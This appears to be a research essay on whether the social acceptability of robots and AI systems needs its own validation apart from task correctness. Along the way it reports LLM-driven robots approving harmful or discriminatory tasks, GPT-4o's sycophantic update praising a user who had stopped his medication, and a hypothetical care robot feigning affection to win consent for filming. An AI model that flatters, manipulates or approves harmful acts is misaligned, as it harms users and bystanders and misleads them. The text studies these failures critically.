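King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) correctly reports that every model failed, but Copilot approved one harmful task while HuggingChat approved ten. The first column is the most informative because feasibility ratings are harder to interpret, since a model that rates a theft as feasible may be right. The models are three years old, so these results don't show how current ones would do.

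The only harmful task that all four chatbots approved was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach. The prompt did not mention permission. Putting a man's crutches in the corner is helpful if he asked for it, but doing it without asking traps him in his chair. Knowing the norm isn't enough for a robot to tell these cases apart, so it would have to ask him. The chatbots' answers also depended on how the task was worded. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat approved photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

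In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues measured how the description of a person changed the instructions that two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, would give a robot. When prompted for the distance a person would prefer, GPT-3.5 output "far" for an autistic person, and Mistral 7B did so for Jewish people and atheists. Mistral 7B also output disgust as the robot's facial expression on seeing people described as Christian, Muslim, Jewish or Iraqi. A metric based on passing distance would score a robot higher for keeping farther away from Jewish people, who could reasonably find the extra distance insulting.

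### When users like the wrong answer

Developers learn a lot from whether users like an assistant's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small trial had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

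The update shows that users can approve of an assistant that serves them badly. The harm can also reach other people. In one widely shared exchange, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and had left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for standing up for themselves. The user might well have given that answer a thumbs-up, but the family had no way to rate it.

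## Is acceptability a separate criterion from task correctness?

An engineer could reply that each case so far only exposes a bad specification. If a delivery robot forces a nurse against the wall, the hospital should write a rule about leaving room. Anyone who thinks acceptability is a criterion of its own has to explain why such rules aren't enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system can meet its full task specification and still behave in a way that people nearby reasonably reject.
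2. Their rejection can carry moral or practical weight.
3. Whether they would reject the behaviour depends on who is present and what they take it to mean, so nobody can settle the matter in a specification written in advance.
4. Therefore acceptability needs its own validation, with the people affected.

A person can reasonably reject behaviour only if she has a reason that others have to take seriously, such as a burden the robot could easily have spared her. The nurse has such a reason, but a man who objects to the robot's colour probably doesn't.

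The two criteria can still overlap. A robot that waits politely for everyone and delivers painkillers an hour late has failed at its task, and the patient would also find it unacceptable.

### Is acceptability just another cost?

Robots often plan by minimising a total penalty for things such as travel time, energy use and closeness to obstacles. An engineer can add a penalty for bothering people. Acceptability would then be part of the task specification, and a robot that bothered people too much would have done its task badly.

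Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built simulated agents along these lines. The agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and part of the reward depends on how well others can do afterwards. In simplified form:

reward = α₁ × reward for the agent's own task + α₂ × value of the outcome to others

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. An agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else, and one with α₁ = 0 ignores its own task. In one of their examples, an agent in a shared workshop carries a tool for its whole shift, long after finishing with it, while others wait. A caring agent would weigh the effort of returning the tool against the others' delay.

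So acceptability can be a term in the agent's objective. But the agent also has to know how much the outcome is worth to others, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that it at least has a probability for each possible value. A programmer can supply these probabilities in a simulated workshop, but in a hospital somebody has to find out from the nurse and the visitor on crutches, then check that the resulting behaviour suits them. The term can't replace this validation because it only records what the hospital learned from it.

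A separate test of acceptability would still be redundant in practice if people's social judgements of a robot followed from how well it works. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues, 2015) compared people's trust in iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, on factual and social questions. The researchers asked 56 adults factual questions, such as which of two bottles was heavier, and social ones, such as whether a swimming cap or flip-flops mattered more at the pool. A hidden operator made the robot disagree with them on all but the most obvious questions, and they could then change their answers. On average, they switched to the robot's answer 31.5% of the time on factual questions and 19.9% on social ones, a significant difference.

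Gaudiello and colleagues also conclude that people don't seem to need to trust a robot's factual answers before they trust its social ones. They base this on the three participants who followed the robot on at least half of the social questions. Those three followed it on 39% of the factual questions, above the group average, so they are poor evidence that the two kinds of trust are independent. The experiment also tested only whether people take a robot's advice, not what they think of how it treats them.

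The narrow-turn trials in Turin are more relevant, because people rated a program that always reached its goal as less safe than one that sometimes failed. There were few ratings, but they suggest that testing task correctness alone would not have been enough.

### Average approval or a floor for each group

If a robot's planner uses acceptability as a number, someone has to combine different people's judgements. Suppose a hospital robot can take three routes to a ward. Staff make up 90% of the people it passes, and visitors on crutches make up 10%. The hospital asks people in both groups whether each route is acceptable and works out the share of each group that says yes. All the figures are invented.

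| Route | Time | Staff | Visitors on crutches | Average | Average minus seconds ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 s | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| Medium | 70 s | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.185 |
| Slow | 95 s | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.945 | −0.005 |

A planner that maximises the last column picks the fast route, which six in ten visitors on crutches find unacceptable. If the hospital instead requires approval of at least 0.70 in each group, the fast route is ruled out. The medium route is the quicker of the remaining two and takes ten seconds longer than the fast one.

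A weighted sum can also favour the medium route, which wins by 0.652 to 0.650 if the planner divides the seconds by 300 instead of 100. But if visitors on crutches then fall from 10% to 5% of passers-by, the fast route wins again, by 0.675 to 0.659. The fast route is just as hard for each of them as before, and they get worse treatment only because there are fewer of them. With the original weights, they would have to make up more than 29% of passers-by before the planner chose the medium route.

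Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe one reward that adds up the outcomes for everyone and another that counts only the outcome for whoever is worst off, an idea they connect with John Rawls. In the hospital example, a planner that maximised only the lowest group's approval would pick the slow route, however long it took. If the planner subtracts the route's time in seconds, divided by 100, from the lowest group's approval, it picks the medium route. A floor instead leaves the robot free to save time once every group is treated well enough.

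Floors have problems too. The result depends on the threshold somebody chooses and on how the hospital defines the groups. If the floor were 0.80 instead of 0.70, only the slow route would pass. If the hospital combined all visitors into one group, it might never see the 0.40. If it treated each person as a group, the floor would become the individual veto that Hansson considers unrealistic.

Approval is also hard to measure in small groups. If 15 out of 20 visitors on crutches approve of the medium route, the true share could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. To be reasonably confident that approval of 75% is above the 70% floor, the hospital would need to ask about 200 of them. Few hospitals could do that, so they would have to consider visitors' reasons as well as percentages. If a visitor explains that he can't turn round in time, that is useful information regardless of how many others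 agree.

### Does it matter only because it affects performance?

A company that accepts all this might still care only about results. People who dislike a robot may ignore it, block it or switch it off, so a long enough performance test would seem to capture everything important about acceptability.

There is some evidence that a robot's manners affect its performance, including its safety. Menon and Holthaus argue in *Does A Loss of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* that an assistive robot can become worse at its safety functions when it loses social credibility, which depends on how well it follows the social norms of its surroundings.

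Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, tested this with 30 people at the Robot House in 2019. Participants solved sudoku puzzles while a robot looked round the house and warned them about hazards: an oven and power plugs that were still on, and a second robot that was overheating. The warnings were identical for all participants. For half of them, the robot kept a suitable distance, approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" For the other half, it passed too close, came up from behind and said "Hey!"

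People tended to respond less to the rude robot, particularly when the hazard seemed minor. Some got up to look and then left the appliance on. But none of the differences was statistically significant, as the researchers had expected with so few participants. They also report that the polite robot did better on every questionnaire scale, although their averages put the rude one slightly ahead on warmth (2.79 to 2.70). The study justifies a larger experiment but doesn't establish the effect. Holthaus and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which drivers switched off speed warnings they found irritating, even though they agreed the warnings made driving safer.

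Performance can also improve when people reject a robot. When the visitor on crutches turned back, the corridor was clearer, so the robot may have arrived sooner. If every slow walker avoided that corridor, deliveries would be faster still, and none of those walkers would be there to complain. A hospital that cared about acceptability only because it affects performance would have to count this as a success. The burden on the visitor therefore has to matter in its own right, even when it doesn't hurt the robot's performance.

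### When people's judgements are unreliable

People nearby may object out of prejudice. Suppose a robot speaks Polish to a Polish patient, and others on the ward complain that they don't want to hear Polish. A survey would record their discomfort, but the hospital could relieve it only by treating the patient worse because he is Polish. Only reasonable rejection counts in the argument, so the hospital can set this complaint aside.

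Hospitals and manufacturers have an interest in calling complaints unreasonable when they would be expensive to fix. They can reduce the risk of unfair dismissals by recording people's reasons along with their ratings, publishing the complaints they set aside, and letting someone independent review those decisions. Some disputes will remain because people also disagree about what is reasonable.

Companies can also manufacture approval, for instance by offering the neighbours free deliveries. This makes acceptance weaker evidence of acceptability, but it doesn't show that acceptability is an illusion. Calling approval manufactured implies that people would judge differently if they were better informed, and validation should target that better-informed judgement.

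People also adapt, and hospital staff who resent a robot in June may barely notice it by December, so a manufacturer might prefer to wait instead of redesigning it. Waiting is sometimes right, but staff who have learned to keep out of the robot's way could give it the same ratings as staff who have learned that it always stops for them. The hospital should therefore ask what people now do differently. It could also ask new staff, whose complaints would show what their colleagues have stopped mentioning.

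### Can a specification settle it in advance?

A hospital could respond to each complaint with a new rule for the robot, such as keeping to one side, waiting for anyone with a walking aid, or staying out of occupied lifts. It should, because these rules would spare people trouble. If the list became complete, engineers would only need to verify that the robot followed it.

Situations can look identical to a robot's sensors and still differ for the people in them. Two women might walk towards the robot at the same speed, neither with a walking stick, but one had a hip operation last month and is terrified of falling. If the sensors can't tell the women apart, no rule based on what the robot senses can treat them differently.

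An engineer could still make the robot stop for everyone, which would suit both women but slow the deliveries. So a specification might sometimes be enough. For example, a robot that moves only at night, through a locked service corridor, might need just one or two rules. But the hospital would still have to check with the people affected that the rules work for them, and check again when the building or the people change. Acceptability therefore needs its own validation, even if a specification can sometimes capture it.

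People also judge behaviour by norms that nobody has written down. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI systems will often have to learn such norms, so human rules need to be legible to machines. They focus especially on what they call silly rules, which bring others no direct material benefit when followed.

One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, although neither custom seems to make the arrows work better. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. But when one man made longer arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him. An AI system that copied only the features that make an arrow fly would break rules that matter a great deal to the Awá.

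Hospitals may have similar rules. Suppose the staff on one ward stand still whenever porters take away a patient who has died. A robot that kept driving along the far side of the corridor wouldn't delay or touch anyone, but many people there would be offended. An engineer who based the specification only on measurable effects on people would leave this rule out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations to explore why groups might have silly rules. Each group had 100 members, who had to decide whether to stay without knowing how many of the others would enforce the rules. Silly rules gave members more chances to find out, with little at stake.

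When these rules took very little effort to enforce, groups with many of them were more likely to survive a false alarm that enforcement had weakened. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had become too weak for membership to be worthwhile. When the rules took more effort to enforce, groups with many of them collapsed quickly. The simulations give a reason not to dismiss a norm just because breaking it doesn't directly hurt anyone, though they can't show why the Awá or a hospital ward keep their customs.

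*Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can learn such norms. It uses 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, that were unlikely to appear as norms in the models' training data. The models had to infer each norm from how a community enforced it. A model that knows the usual customs of hospitals would need this ability to learn the customs of a particular ward.

Engineers could also specify a method for working out what is acceptable, instead of a list of rules. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that an AI system could treat rules as stored results of what the people concerned would agree to. When a rule no longer fits, the system would work out what they would agree to now. For example, an "emergency vehicles only" sign may lose its point once the emergency is over.

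*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly notes that an AI system guided by judgement should in principle cope better with changing circumstances than one guided by fixed rules. Either approach could help in unforeseen situations. But a robot can be wrong about what people would agree to, and its developers can find this out only by comparing its conclusions with what those people think.

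### Rude, charming and unnoticed systems

Behaviour can be acceptable without being pleasant. Suppose a rescue robot shoves past people on a smoky staircase, shouts at a man who has stopped to film, and drags him out by his coat. He might rate the robot as unfriendly and frightening, but he could hardly complain that it should have asked politely and left him in the smoke. The same behaviour would be unacceptable from a robot delivering lunch.

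Holthaus uses impoliteness as an example of behaviour that can be socially credible but not acceptable, which ties acceptability closely to manners. If acceptability instead means fitness for the situation, urgency can justify a good deal of rudeness. Designers should still check that shouting gets people to move, because the sudoku study suggests that a rude warning may be less effective.

A charming robot can be worse than a rude one if its charm misleads people. Suppose a care-home robot tells a lonely resident it missed her all night. She lets it film her room because she believes it cares about her, and she gives it the highest rating. Holthaus describes a robot that pretends to empathise as acceptable but not credible. But this resident's approval depends on a false belief that the manufacturer encouraged. A researcher could explain how the robot works and what happens to the video,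 then ask her again. If she changed her mind, her second answer would be better evidence of acceptability. The same check would help with sycophantic chatbots.

People who know a robot is pretending may still approve of it. Some residents will say they enjoyed it anyway, and if nobody else is affected, that is a good reason to let them keep it. A resident with dementia may not be able to make this judgement, so someone who knows her would have to help.

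A system that nobody notices is the hardest to test. Suppose hospital software reserves a lift for the delivery robot, and everyone else waits an extra forty seconds without knowing why. Nobody complains about the robot, just as nobody complains about a robot that works alone in a tunnel at night and gives them no reason to. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital would have to explain the reservations to the people waiting and ask whether they mind. They may not mind if the robot is carrying blood. The argument should therefore include behaviour that people would reasonably reject if they knew about it, as well as behaviour they already reject.

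### Side effects and whose values count

AI safety researchers study a related problem called side effects, the unwanted changes a system makes while pursuing its objective. A standard example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase was on its shortest path.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the system to do other tasks later in the same environment. A robot that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it later. This makes side effects easier to define, but the definition doesn't cover what happened to the visitor on crutches. He turned back and left the corridor as it was, so the robot could still do any later task its owner might ask for.

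Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed their method partly to fill this gap, by considering what other people will be able to do. They quote an earlier observation by AI safety researchers: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." One version of their reward penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives no credit for leaving them better off. A robot therefore couldn't make up for a loss to the nurse by doing a favour for the visitor, though it could by doing something else for the nurse.

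*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed side effects among several agents as a problem for future research. To solve it, researchers would need to know how each agent's side effects change the others' behaviour and rewards. For a hospital robot, that largely means knowing who has to move out of the way and how much they mind.

Another line of research comes closer to validation because it compares a robot's behaviour with what a person wants instead of with a written specification. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) treats a robot as aligned if, in every situation s:

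V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the best result that any behaviour could achieve from situation s, by the human's own standards. V(s) is the result that the robot's behaviour achieves, and ε is the largest shortfall the researchers allow. They look for short tests that can establish that the robot stays within this limit, much as a driving test uses a few situations to judge how someone will drive in general.

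But the definition takes one human's values as the ground truth. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reviews this research for mobile robots and describes the aim as checking a robot's behaviour against its operator's intentions. If the pharmacist cares only about speed, a robot could match the pharmacist's values perfectly (ε = 0) and still force the nurse against the wall.

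Researchers could repeat the test for everyone nearby, but they couldn't set ε to zero for all of them. If a nurse and a porter each want the robot to let them through first, it can't give both their best result. The researchers would have to decide how much each person may lose, which is the same choice the hospital faces between an average and a floor.

### Can engineers prove that a robot deserves trust?

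Salehi Fathabadi, in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, a position paper from 2025, proposes extending formal verification from safety to trust. Engineers would write trust as a mathematical statement and prove it alongside the safety requirements. The paper's example amounts to this:

trustworthy(action, context, user) = explainable to the user, and predictable in the task, and safe within the constraints

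Researchers would define each part by the robot behaviours that experiments have linked to trust. The definitions could vary with the situation and the user, so a surgeon and a first-time visitor might need different explanations.

Salehi Fathabadi's proposal rightly asks engineers to show that a robot's behaviour justifies trust, instead of looking for ways to make people trust it. Proof is also useful once people have said what they need. If visitors want the robot to wait outside an occupied aisle, engineers can prove that it does so in every state of their model. Factory engineers already do something similar when they apply force limits that researchers based on people's reports of pain.

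However, a robot can satisfy all three parts of the formula and still be unacceptable. Suppose it announces that it will drive down the middle of the corridor because that is the quickest way, and does so at a safe speed every day at noon. The nurse understands the explanation, knows what the robot will do and is in no danger, but she still has to press herself against the wall. The formula also leaves out people who are not users, such as the visitor on crutches.

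A proof also can't be more certain than the experiments behind it. If 80% of people in a study trusted a robot that explained its stops, engineers can prove that their robot always explains its stops, but not that the next person will trust it. Salehi Fathabadi says it is an open challenge to check that formal trust verification improves people's trust in practice. Researchers would have to test this with people, so the proposal adds a useful kind of verification but still depends on validation.

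The paper also overstates the evidence for a gap between safety and trust. Salehi Fathabadi writes that mathematical proofs of safety consistently fail to produce trust, and cites a survey in which 44% of people worldwide were comfortable with businesses using AI. That survey question doesn't measure how people respond to a formally verified robot.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which contain its main technical requirements for high-risk AI systems, do not require social acceptability. They do not support Salehi Fathabadi's further claim that regulatory frameworks, including the Act, "explicitly require both technical compliance and social acceptability" for robotic systems. If the claim were true, many manufacturers would soon have a legal duty to validate acceptability. The Act's introduction mentions "wide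 acceptance", but only of the legal definition of an AI system.

The nearest provision is in the section on risk management. It requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of July 2026. A robot that keeps disabled visitors from reaching a ward might well affect their fundamental rights. A robot that makes a nurse stand against the wall several times a day probably wouldn't affect hers, although she could reasonably object to it.

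Article 9 also doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, argued that stakeholders should be more involved in these judgements, but the final article doesn't require this. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand, which is closer to verification than to asking the people affected. The Act encourages codes of conduct that promote stakeholders' participation in design, but these are voluntary.

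The European Union has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For robots that count as machinery, the Machinery Regulation's rules on stress and planned actions come closer to requiring acceptability than Article 9 does. But they don't oblige a robot to tell a visitor what it will do next.
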